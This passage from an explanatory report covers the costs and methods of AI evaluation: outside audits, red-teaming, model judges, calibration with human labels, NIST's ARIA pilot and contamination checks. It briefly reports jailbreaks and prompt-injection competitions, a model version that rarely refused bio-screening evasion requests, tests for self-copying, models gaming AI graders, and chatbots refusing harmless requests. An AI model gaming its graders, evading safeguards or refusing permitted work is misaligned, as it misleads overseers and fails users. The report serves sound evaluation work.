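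BBQ is an open benchmark, so any number of companies can benefit from those two years of work. The owner of a private test bears the whole cost of developing it. Open tests can still take a lot of work to use. Anthropic dropped BIG-bench, a free collection of 204 tests, after finding it too unwieldy to install and run.

Outside testing also takes up the tested company's time. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, examined Anthropic's models for dangerous abilities such as copying themselves or gathering resources. Anthropic had expected this to be straightforward but ended up providing full-time scientific and engineering support, which took staff away from its internal tests.

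ARC, like most auditors, told Anthropic little about its methods, to protect the integrity of the test. After reading the final report, Anthropic concluded that it could have helped ARC find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about those methods. Getting a model to perform at its limit takes skill, and most of the people with that skill work for developers. An auditor that accepts their help may find more, but it becomes more dependent on the company it is auditing.

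### Calendar time

Some tests have to fit into the few weeks before a release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the dates for one outside assessment of biological risks:

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 26 October | OpenAI gives SecureBio access to the model |
| 30 October | SecureBio delivers preliminary findings |
| 6 November | OpenAI supplies updated versions |
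| 13 November | SecureBio delivers its final report |
| 17 November | OpenAI releases the model |

The most important finding was that an early version, running without the separate filters OpenAI uses to block dangerous biological content, rarely refused requests in a test about evading biological screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused all of them. Versions with the full safeguards had refused throughout. SecureBio and OpenAI were therefore able to find a weakness in one layer of protection, repair it and test the repair within eighteen days.

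Experts at the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a method that defeats a model's safeguards across many requests. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed this. But in April AISI could not properly test the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). The cost of expert labour is unlikely to explain the lack of a proper retest, because even five specialists each working six hours on the attack at $500 an hour would have cost only $15,000.

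### Harm to workers who read disturbing output

Red-teaming burdens the testers, who have to read the harmful answers they provoke, and the work can be very unevenly distributed. In Anthropic's 2022 red-team exercise, about 50 people made some 80% of the 38,961 attacks, an average of roughly 620 each. The model gave two replies at every turn, so these workers received at least 1,200 replies each on average. If their attacks succeeded at the average rate, as judged by the workers themselves, more than 200 of each person's attacks produced something harmful.

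Alvarado Garcia and colleagues also cite research finding that workers who curated red-teaming prompts had to make difficult judgment calls without clear guidance or support. An organizer can warn people before they accept a task, let them skip items without losing pay, limit the time they spend on the worst material and offer counselling. These measures cost money, so a very low price per label may mean the supplier has left them out.

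Model judges reduce the amount people have to read, but they do not always reduce the harm to those readers. In the test by Wan and colleagues, about 5% of the 1,040 responses were real successes for the attacker. The automatic evaluators disagreed on 112 responses, and 35% of those were real successes. People who read only those 112 would have had about a ninth of the work, but each hour of reading would have contained about seven times as much harmful material. An employer should therefore not set safe working hours by the number of items alone.

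### Automated attackers compared with people

AI models can also write the attacks. OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra, so an attack that uses 1,000 of each costs 6 cents. The two competitions paid about 10 and 15 cents in prizes per attempt. Automation is far cheaper than paying specialists by the hour but only slightly cheaper than a well-attended competition. Its main advantages are that it can start at any time and repeat exactly the same test.

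Few studies compare people and machines on the same targets, and their results are mixed. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people on 30 security challenges. Automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%, although people who succeeded by hand were often faster. Only 5.2% of participants used automation, and they were probably already more skilled, so the gap overstates how much automation would help an average tester.

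People did much better in Scale AI's *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024). Human testers achieved more than 70% of a standard set of harmful goals against defences where the reported success rates of automated attacks were below 10%. But the testers could hold a whole conversation while the automated attacks were limited to a single message, so the difference reflects the number of turns as well as who was attacking. Both studies are also too old to show much about the AI attackers of late 2026.

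Anthropic has reported that when it used models instead of people for the red-teaming that went into training Claude, human judges found the resulting models more harmless than ones that people had red-teamed. This supports using automated attacks as a source of training data, but it does not show that they find the same faults as people, because a model can become safer on average and still have a serious weakness that no automated attack has found.

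A fairer test would give people and an AI attacker the same targets and budget, then count the distinct failures each found. Suppose people find 30 and the AI attacker finds 50, with 15 on both lists, for a total of 65. People found 15 of the 50 failures that the AI attacker found, or 30%. If the two searches are independent, people probably found about 30% of all failures, which implies that there are about 100 and that about 35 remain undiscovered.

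Biologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many of them turn up in a second catch. In red-teaming, the estimate is probably too low, because people and machines both tend to find the easy failures first. It would still be more informative than a comparison of success rates, since an automated attacker can produce thousands of successes by rewording one idea.

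Once people discover an attack, machines can repeat it. The organizers of the indirect prompt injection competition did this when they reran 44 successful human attacks against other models. AI can also write ordinary test questions. In 2023, Anthropic's models produced tests in minutes that would have taken people days or months to write, but the company still relied on people to verify them.

### Model judges compared with human raters

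A judgment by GPT-6 Astra that uses 3,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens costs 13 cents. Judging 500 answers three times each would cost $195, less than 1% of the $22,500 for skilled human raters. A single pass costs $65. Each further pass adds less information than a new rater would, because the same judge tends to repeat its mistakes.

An automatically scored evaluation can still be expensive, because the evaluator also has to run the model under test. ARC Prize reports that running GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 cost $26,000 with the standard setup and $19,000 with the adapted one. The standard run cost more than the 1,500 careful human judgments in the example, although no human rater scored it. A run of AlpacaEval, an early chatbot test that used a model judge, cost $5 to $15 in 2024. According to Interconnects, even such small bills added up for university laboratories that depended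 on free computing credits.

Cheaper judges can handle many easy cases. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Padman, 2026) compared a judge that returns only a verdict with 16 others, using human reviewers who did not know which judge had given which verdict. The verdict-only judge came within three percentage points of the strongest judge on ordinary preferences and on factual claims that came with evidence, at 0.36% of the price. The gap was larger when a judge had to check a derivation or reject an elaborate wrong answer.

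On several benchmarks, most of that gap came from cases where the cheap judge had low confidence. A system that accepted the cheap judge's high-confidence verdicts and sent the rest to the stronger judge kept 99% of the stronger judge's accuracy. Sending a fifth of the cases to the stronger judge would cost about a fifth as much as using it for everything. An evaluator could also send the uncertain cases to people. In the 500-answer example, three raters would then judge 100 answers for $4,500. This arrangement still misses errors that the cheap judge makes with high confidence.

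How often automatic graders agree with people depends heavily on the task. OpenAI's automatic grader for GDPval agreed with human experts about 66% of the time, close to the 71% agreement between two experts. But chance alone would give about 50%, so the figures reflect the difficulty of comparing professional work as much as the quality of the grader.

Experts can also write a scoring guide instead of judging each answer. For its long scientific tasks, AISI has experts write grading guidance, which software uses to score the answers at minimal cost. In the formula, paying the experts becomes a set-up cost instead of an expense that grows with every answer. This works best when the experts can anticipate what a good answer will contain.

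### TASTE: judging proposals for safety research

Model judges do much worse on questions that divide experts. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether models can tell which AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. This matters because developers hope to automate some of this research, and poor judgment at the start can waste months of work.

The team had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals in response to 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them scored the proposals for each question, first alone and then in pairs, where they discussed their disagreements and could revise their scores. For every five questions, each researcher spent 90 minutes reading and 60 minutes in discussion. This took about 90 hours of expert time in total.

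Before the discussions, researchers agreed on the better of two proposals only 53% of the time, barely more often than chance. Recordings of the discussions showed several causes. In 17% of the disagreements, one person had misread the proposal. In 23%, the researchers had different expectations, for example about how well a technique would work in new situations. In another 21%, they weighed importance, novelty and the chance of success differently. Discussion can correct a misreading but may not settle the other two kinds of disagreement.

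Baig and colleagues found that agreement rose to 68% when they kept only judgments that researchers made with strong confidence after discussion. They also required a gap of at least two points between the scores and limited how often each proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs, on which other researchers' scores matched the chosen label about 77% of the time. The exercise took nearly an hour of expert time per usable pair.

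Claude Fable 5 scored highest of the 19 models, matching the researchers' preferences 60% of the time. The lowest score was about 41%, and guessing would give 50%. With 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten points either way, so Fable 5 only just beat chance and none of the others clearly did. The real uncertainty is larger because some proposals appear in as many as ten pairs.

Two faults partly explain the result. Reversing the order of the proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original research question, despite instructions not to. When the team removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points, but only 18 pairs were suitable for this test. More computing effort raised Fable 5's score from 48% to 60%. No other model improved consistently in both formats the team tried.

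A reader of the online announcement of *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had enough time to form a considered opinion. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and Fable 5 used few tokens and could not search the web. The objection is fair if the test is meant to measure the best that people or models can do, but it matters less to someone deciding whether to replace a quick human review with an equally quick model review.

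The labels also record opinions, since nobody carried out the research to see which proposal was better. Anthropic says the team looked for cases where people agreed, because disagreement leaves the right answer unclear. But choosing such cases makes the test easier for people, so the 77% does not apply to research proposals in general.

Models have done much better when an experiment can settle the question. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave 20 models and 24 human experts eight open-ended AI research problems. The models designed experiments, and a separate coding agent ran them. Claude Opus 5.5 was about 2.3 times as compute-efficient as the best expert on each task (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), and its runs cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts' on average. In *TasteVal*, measured results guide the next experiment and determine the score, while a judge in *TASTE* must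 assess proposals without any results.

### Calibrating a model judge with human labels

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) describes a way to test whether a model judge is good enough to replace people, using only a modest set of human labels. The test leaves out one human annotator at a time and checks whether that person or the model agrees better with the remaining annotators. If the model does well enough in most of these comparisons, the evaluator has a statistical case for using it. On ten datasets, Calderon and colleagues found that models could sometimes replace people, depending on the model, the task and the wording of the instructions.

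Human labels can also correct the judge's overall result. Suppose a judge reads 10,000 answers and accepts 70% of them. People then label a random sample of 300. Within that sample, the judge accepts 72% and people accept 66%, so the judge is too generous by six points. The corrected estimate for all 10,000 answers is

70% + (66% − 72%) = 64%

The uncertainty depends on how often the judge and the people disagree. If they disagree on 30 of the 300 answers, the margin of error is about 3.6 percentage points. The 300 human labels alone would give a margin of 5.4 points, and reducing that to 3.6 would take about 650 human labels. Using the judge therefore saves about 350 human labels, or $5,250 at $15 each. Running the judge on all 10,000 answers costs $1,300 at 13 cents each, so the net saving is nearly $4,000.

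A poor judge can make the estimate worse. If the judge disagreed with people on 90 answers instead of 30, with the same overall acceptance rates, the margin would grow to about six points. The evaluator would then get a better estimate from the 300 human labels alone.

Choosing the sample carefully can reduce the number of labels needed to measure how well the judge agrees with people. The method that Unell and colleagues developed works as follows:

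1. The judge and several other models score every answer.
2. A program measures how closely the judge agrees with the other models across the whole set.
3. The program draws 20 random samples and selects the one in which that agreement is closest to its value for the whole set.
4. People label only the answers in the selected sample, and the evaluator compares their labels with the judge's.

Across 15 datasets, the method reduced average error by 18.7% compared with ordinary random sampling, equivalent to needing 32.5% fewer labels. In a medical example, it saved $1,041.67 in expert labelling. The method assumes that a sample representative of how often the models agree with one another is also representative of how often the judge agrees with people. That assumption is weakest where all the models make the same mistake.

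### Errors that a judge shares with the tested model

If a model judge has learned the same false fact as the model it is testing, it will mark the mistake as correct. Adding more judges does not help if they have learned it too, just as adding more crowd workers does not help when an answer misleads everyone. Judges may also give higher scores to long answers or answers that resemble their own. An average correction across several models would hide this last bias, because the judge would score models similar to itself too high and the others too low.

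A random human-labelled sample will reveal common shared errors if the labellers notice them. If crowd workers miss confident mistakes, the correction will carry the same error into the judge's scores. Rare errors may not appear in the sample. An error that affects 1% of answers has a 5% chance of being absent from 300 random answers, and one that affects 0.1% has a 74% chance. The corrected total could still be accurate in both cases, but the evaluator would not know which answers were wrong or how serious the mistakes were.

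Shared faults can include social prejudice as well as factual error. Chehbouni and colleagues cite research that found bias against Black and queer online communities in safety classifiers and other moderation tools. If a judge and a chatbot have the same bias, both might treat harmless language from these groups as unsafe, and the judge would then approve the chatbot's unnecessary refusals. To detect this, an evaluator needs enough labels from members of those communities to report the results separately.

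Training can make the problem worse. If a developer rewards a model for answers that an AI grader scores highly, the model may learn to produce answers that raise its score but serve the user poorly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, described GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may differ from what the user wants. This is one commentator's impression, but it illustrates why a calibration from an older model may not apply to a newer one. Repeating the 300-answer check with one skilled rater per answer would cost $4,500 for each new model, a fifth of the cost of the original 1,500 judgments.

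## The methods on the same systems and alongside open benchmarks

A system can look safe in one kind of test and risky in another. To find out how much of the difference comes from the method, an evaluator has to use several methods on the same system. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) did this in a pilot of its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme. The pilot's report, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025), describes tests of seven applications from five organizations.

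### NIST's ARIA pilot

Each application was a chatbot that had to handle one or more of three tasks:

- TV Spoilers: answer questions about a series without revealing what happens after a chosen episode
- Meal Planner: suggest meals that fit the user's diet, allergies and preferences
- Pathfinder: plan trips using real places and workable routes.

The tasks are harmless substitutes for more serious risks, so testers can repeat them without handling anything dangerous. A plot twist represents private or dangerous information, an unsuitable recipe represents poor service to particular groups, and an impossible route represents confident falsehoods in general. But an application that keeps a plot twist secret may not protect a patient's records as well, and NIST still has to establish how closely the substitutes match the real risks.

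Applications went through three kinds of test. In scripted tests, an engineer typically ran a fixed set of prompts: three about television, eight about meals and five about trips. In red-teaming, people tried to make the application break its rules. In field tests, people used it for ordinary purposes, such as asking about a series of their choice, until they felt they had the information they needed.

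An application broke the rules if it released prohibited content or withheld permitted content. An application that refused every request would therefore fail, even though its attack success rate would be zero, the best possible score.

The *Draft NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024) gives each kind of test a different purpose. Scripted tests are meant to confirm that an application works as its developer claims. Red-teaming is meant to show how many violations people can provoke and under what conditions. Field tests are meant to show what ordinary users encounter and how they perceive it.

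Seven annotators made 1,582 annotations of 508 dialogues, according to NIST (2025). Four of them judged whether the application had broken a rule. The red-teamers and field testers also filled in questionnaires.

### Why a different test showed the highest risk each time

NIST published scores for three examples, on a scale from 0 to 10 where higher means riskier:

| Application | Scripted tests | Red-teaming | Ordinary use | Overall |
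|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trip planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| TV spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

The scores for red-teaming and ordinary use are each the average of two parts, one from the annotators and one from the questionnaires. The score for scripted tests comes only from the annotators. The overall score is the highest of the three, so good results in one kind of test cannot offset bad results in another.

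The TV application's high score in ordinary use came from the median marks for helpfulness, completeness and satisfaction, which were in the middle of the scale and count as 5.00. The median field tester strongly disagreed that the application had revealed any spoilers, which counts as 0. Annotators, however, gave the same dialogues a score of 3.26 for rule violations. Some of these violations may have been cases where the application withheld information it was allowed to give. Testers may also have read spoilers without recognizing them, since they could ask about programmes they had never seen.

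The result also depends on how NIST combined the answers. It took the median of the field testers' scores on five questions, which is 5.00. Using the mean, 3.33, would reduce the application's score for ordinary use from 4.29 to 3.46, just below its score for red-teaming.

The three kinds of test also used different sets of questions, which complicates comparison. Annotators answered only five questions in all three, including whether the application worked as claimed and whether it broke a rule. On those five, red-teaming has the highest average for the trip planner (3.04, against 2.13 in ordinary use) and for the TV application (3.74, against 2.88), as one would expect when testers are trying to cause trouble.

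The exception is the meal planner, which did worst in the scripted tests even on the shared questions. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) suggests three possible reasons: users overlooked faults that annotators noticed, the application handles single scripted messages badly, or the script does not resemble real meal planning.

Annotators also read the field testers' dialogues and, on the five shared questions, gave them an average of 2.84, against 6.30 for the scripted ones. Overlooked faults therefore cannot explain most of the gap. The script is a more likely cause. Several prompts begin as if a conversation were already under way, with phrases such as "Ok, thanks", which could confuse an application that received each message separately. Greenberg and colleagues also point out that the high scores came from small samples.

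The other scores are uncertain too. Greenberg and colleagues report 19 field testers, 51 red-teamers and 196 annotated sessions for this part of the work. The question about low-value information seems to show almost nothing about how the three applications differ. All three scored 4.69 in red-teaming and 7.41 or 7.42 in ordinary use, although they did different jobs.

NIST warns against comparing the applications, because the examples involve different applications and tasks and the scores have no margins of error. The meal planner's score of 6.30 does not mean it is more than twice as risky as the trip planner. Random error also tends to inflate the highest of the three scores, which is the one used. If an application were equally risky in all three tests and each score had the same independent error, the highest would overstate the risk by 0.85 standard errors on average.

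### Rule violations before and after calibration

The pilot report gives two counts of the annotators' judgments about rule violations:

| Judgment | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Violation | 185 | 49 |
| No violation | 445 | 218 |
| Unable to determine | 111 | none listed |
| No determination | 223 | none listed |
| Total | 964 | 267 |

*The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document* (Schwartz, Waters and colleagues, 2024) describes a plan for calibration in which annotators would discuss hard cases and a formal review would settle disagreements by consensus. If the reviewers could not reach consensus, they would record the different judgments without taking a majority vote. This differs from calibration in many laboratories, where an instrument is adjusted against a known standard.

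If the pilot followed this plan, the second count consists of judgments that annotators had discussed and reviewed. The number of violations fell by almost three-quarters, but their share of all judgments barely changed, from 19% to 18%. Among judgments that gave a definite yes or no, the share fell from 29% to 18%. Annotators may have changed their minds, or the second count may cover different dialogues. It cannot cover all 508 dialogues, because it contains only 267 judgments.

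The calibrated count is probably the better guide to whether those dialogues broke the rules. The first count is more informative about how hard the question was, since annotators gave no definite answer about a third of the time.

NIST has continued the programme and in September 2026 published the *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, which sets out the components of this kind of evaluation. ARIA does not certify products, as GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* explains, so a low score is not official approval.

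### GPT-4o-mini in votes and on benchmarks

An older case shows how far public votes and benchmarks can diverge. GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap model that OpenAI released in July 2024, once tied for first place on Arena with the full-sized GPT-4o, according to EEWorld.

To explain GPT-4o-mini's ranking, Lambert read some of its battles against Claude 3.5 Sonnet and described two causes in Interconnects. GPT-4o-mini wrote in a distinctive style with lists and line breaks, and Claude refused slightly too many requests. Arena later corrected for length and formatting, which moved GPT-4o-mini down the ranking. The correction does not remove the advantage a model gains by answering when its competitor refuses, but users may reasonably care about refusals.

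Benchmark results varied widely:

- On MMLU, it was just behind Meta's Llama 3 70B, according to *Mini but Mighty*.
- On Aider's polyglot test, which covers several programming languages, it scored 4%. Willison listed this result in January 2025 beside 16% for Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B, a downloadable model, and 62% for OpenAI's o1.
- On an index that combines more than 42 benchmarks, it scored 126, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-4o mini*. Epoch AI's *GPT-4o (Aug 2024)* gives 127 for that version of the larger model.

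The two index scores come from different dates, so the one-point gap may mean little. But the combined index also put GPT-4o-mini close to GPT-4o, so the scores don't show that the votes were simply wrong and the benchmarks right. The programming test did reveal a serious weakness in GPT-4o-mini, and a company choosing a model to write code should have relied mostly on that test. A company that needed a pleasant assistant for simple questions could have learned more from the votes.

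Llama 3.1 405B, released the same month, had similarly split results. Arena's voters ranked it below the latest Gemini Pro and above Claude 3 Opus. On Scale AI's leaderboard, it ranked first for following instructions but not on harder tasks. The lead on Meta's Llama team considered Arena a good indicator of tone and of performance on simple prompts, but not of complex reasoning or coding ability.

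Similarly, in Epoch's more recent test of real work, from November 2026, even the top models on its benchmark index fell short of the employee standard.

### Private copies of public tests

When a model does better on a benchmark than with human judges, contamination is one possible reason. An evaluator can check for it by asking people to write new questions in the style of the public ones, keeping them secret, and scoring the model's answers automatically.

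Scale AI produced GSM1k in 2024 as a private counterpart to GSM8K, a public test of school mathematics. It contains about 1,000 new problems of similar difficulty. Some models scored up to about eight percentage points lower on the new problems than on GSM8K, while many leading models showed little sign of a drop.

Small drops can be due to chance. The public test has about 1,300 problems, so a model whose true accuracy is 80% on both sets could easily get scores that differ by about three points. Chance could therefore explain a drop of two points, but is unlikely to explain a drop of eight.

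The new problems might also be harder. Comparing several models helps separate the two explanations. If every model's score drops by five points, the new set is probably harder. If one model's score drops by eight and the others hardly change, that model probably benefited from being familiar with the public test. It may not have memorized the answers, because training on many similar problems can have the same effect.

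In August 2026 NIST launched the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation, which tests models in a closed-off environment on data their developers have not seen (Bordoloi, 2026, *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment*). The programme began with image analysis in three fields, including quantum science. A closed-off environment can also stop questions from leaking during the test, provided the evaluator runs the model there instead of sending the questions to the developer.

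### Turning findings into test items

Red-teaming can supply new benchmark questions. Mark Przybocki, who heads the NIST division responsible for ARIA, told GovCIO Media & Research that red-team findings can lead to later evaluations of effects nobody had anticipated.

NIST's instructions to red-teamers give an example of a fault that suits this treatment: a trip planner that offers driving directions from San Diego to Honolulu. An evaluator could turn it into a test in five steps:

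1. Describe the fault in general terms: the application gives a road route between places that no road connects.
2. Write 100 requests for impossible routes and 100 similar requests for real ones.
3. Ask people who did not write the requests to check the expected answers.
4. Give the developers half of each set and keep the other half secret.
5. Run both halves after every repair, and ask new testers to look for other faults.

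The requests for real routes show whether the application has started refusing every question about driving. The impossible routes kept secret from the developers show whether the repair works beyond the examples they have seen. If the application handles 49 of the 50 impossible routes they have seen but only 35 of the 50 secret ones, they have mostly fixed the examples rather than the underlying fault.

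Evidence from ordinary use can improve benchmarks in the same way. Weidinger and colleagues give the example of AI-written code that works but that users often misunderstand and misapply. A benchmark that only runs the code would not detect this, so its designers could add a test of how easy the code is to understand. Weidinger and colleagues also describe WildBench, from the research institute AllenAI, as a promising step towards building tests from real conversations.

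Human raters can also check the answer key. Suppose experts check a random sample of 200 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions and find 12 wrong answers in the key. The estimated error rate is 6%, with a margin of error of about three percentage points. A model that answered every question correctly would score only about 94%, so a difference between scores of 93% and 95% could reflect errors in the key more than the models' ability.

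Errors in the key are probably more common among the questions on which a leading model disagrees with it, but checking only those questions favours that model. Experts would correct the errors that lowered its score and leave the ones that raised it. A fairer check includes a random sample of the questions the model was marked as getting right.

### A release decision with conflicting results

Suppose a health insurer wants to replace the model in a chat assistant that explains what its policies cover. The planning guide *PREP-Eval v1.0* has evaluators define success before choosing methods, so the insurer first sets two conditions. Experts must not find serious errors more often than with the current model, and red-teamers must not find any repeatable way to see another customer's records. The insurer will consider customers' preferences only if the new model meets both conditions.

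The insurer then gets these invented results:

| Test | Current model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Open benchmark, 2,000 questions | 88% correct | 91% correct |
| Private copy of the benchmark, 300 questions | 87% correct | 86% correct |
| Crowd preference, 1,000 comparisons without ties | 42% | 58% |
| Expert review, 200 answers from each model | 8 serious errors | 18 serious errors |
| Red-teaming | No way found to see other customers' records | Two repeatable ways found |

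The new model leads by three points on the open benchmark, which is more than chance would easily produce, since the margin of error is about two points. On the private copy, it trails by one point. This four-point change suggests contamination but does not prove it, because the margin of error on that change is nearly six points. The insurer should neither accuse the developer of training on the test nor count the benchmark lead as an advantage.

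The crowd and the experts disagree more sharply. The crowd's preference for the new model is well outside the margin of error of about three points. The experts found serious errors in 9% of the new model's answers and 4% of the current model's, a difference just outside the margin of error of nearly five points.

Both results can be correct. Hosking and colleagues showed that crowd workers often miss errors in confident answers. The insurer can check for this by showing raters the 18 faulty answers beside the current model's answers to the same questions. If raters prefer the faulty answer in 13 cases, a pleasant style is probably hiding errors that could cost customers money. Their votes would still show which style customers like, and the developers could try to make the model answer accurately in that style.

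The red-team result blocks the release whatever the averages are. Suppose the weakness is in the software that fetches customer records. After the developers repair it, the testers repeat both attacks with variations, and new testers try to find other ways in. The developers also correct the model's explanations of the policies, and experts review a new sample of answers.

If the new version meets both conditions, the insurer can release it to a small random group of customers and have experts read 300 of the conversations. At the old error rate of 9%, the experts would expect to find about 27 serious errors. If they found none, the true rate would probably be below 1% for customers and questions like those in the trial. The insurer could then extend the release in stages and keep checking new conversations.

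### How to interpret disagreement

When two methods give different results, the evaluator should first check whether they measured the same thing. In the insurer's case, the crowd measured preference and the experts measured errors, so the results do not contradict each other. If the methods did measure the same thing, the next possibilities are chance, mistakes by the raters and unrealistic test conditions. A follow-up test can often distinguish between them:

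| Disagreement | Possible explanations | Useful follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| High score on a public benchmark, low score on a private copy | Contamination, or harder new questions | Compare the drop across several models |
| Crowd likes the answers, experts do not | Unnoticed errors, or different priorities | Ask the experts to separate factual errors from matters of taste |
| Scripted tests find no fault, red-teamers do | The script leaves out hostile or unusual requests | Reproduce the failure and write new test items from it |
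| Scripted tests find faults, ordinary users are satisfied | An unrealistic script, or faults that users miss | Ask annotators to review the users' conversations |
| Red-teamers find nothing, users report harm | The testers looked for the wrong failures or had too little time | Revise the threat model and test again |

Averaging the results would hide the information the evaluator needs. In the insurer's case, a good preference score could cancel out a leak of medical records. ARIA avoids this by using the highest risk score, although one unreliable test can then determine the overall result. For a serious fault that testers can reproduce, a separate pass-or-fail condition is clearer than an average or a maximum.

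How much weight each result deserves depends on the decision. Someone choosing a model for casual conversation can accept a few factual errors if people enjoy its answers, but a hospital cannot. Draft guidance from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation recommends that evaluators report the uncertainty of benchmark scores and avoid applying them beyond their intended scope, according to ExecutiveGov.

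Agreement between methods also needs checking. Weidinger and colleagues recommend combining several methods because none is perfect, but this works best when the methods have different weaknesses. If the same model judge scores two tests and misses the same failures in both, the second test does not help detect them.
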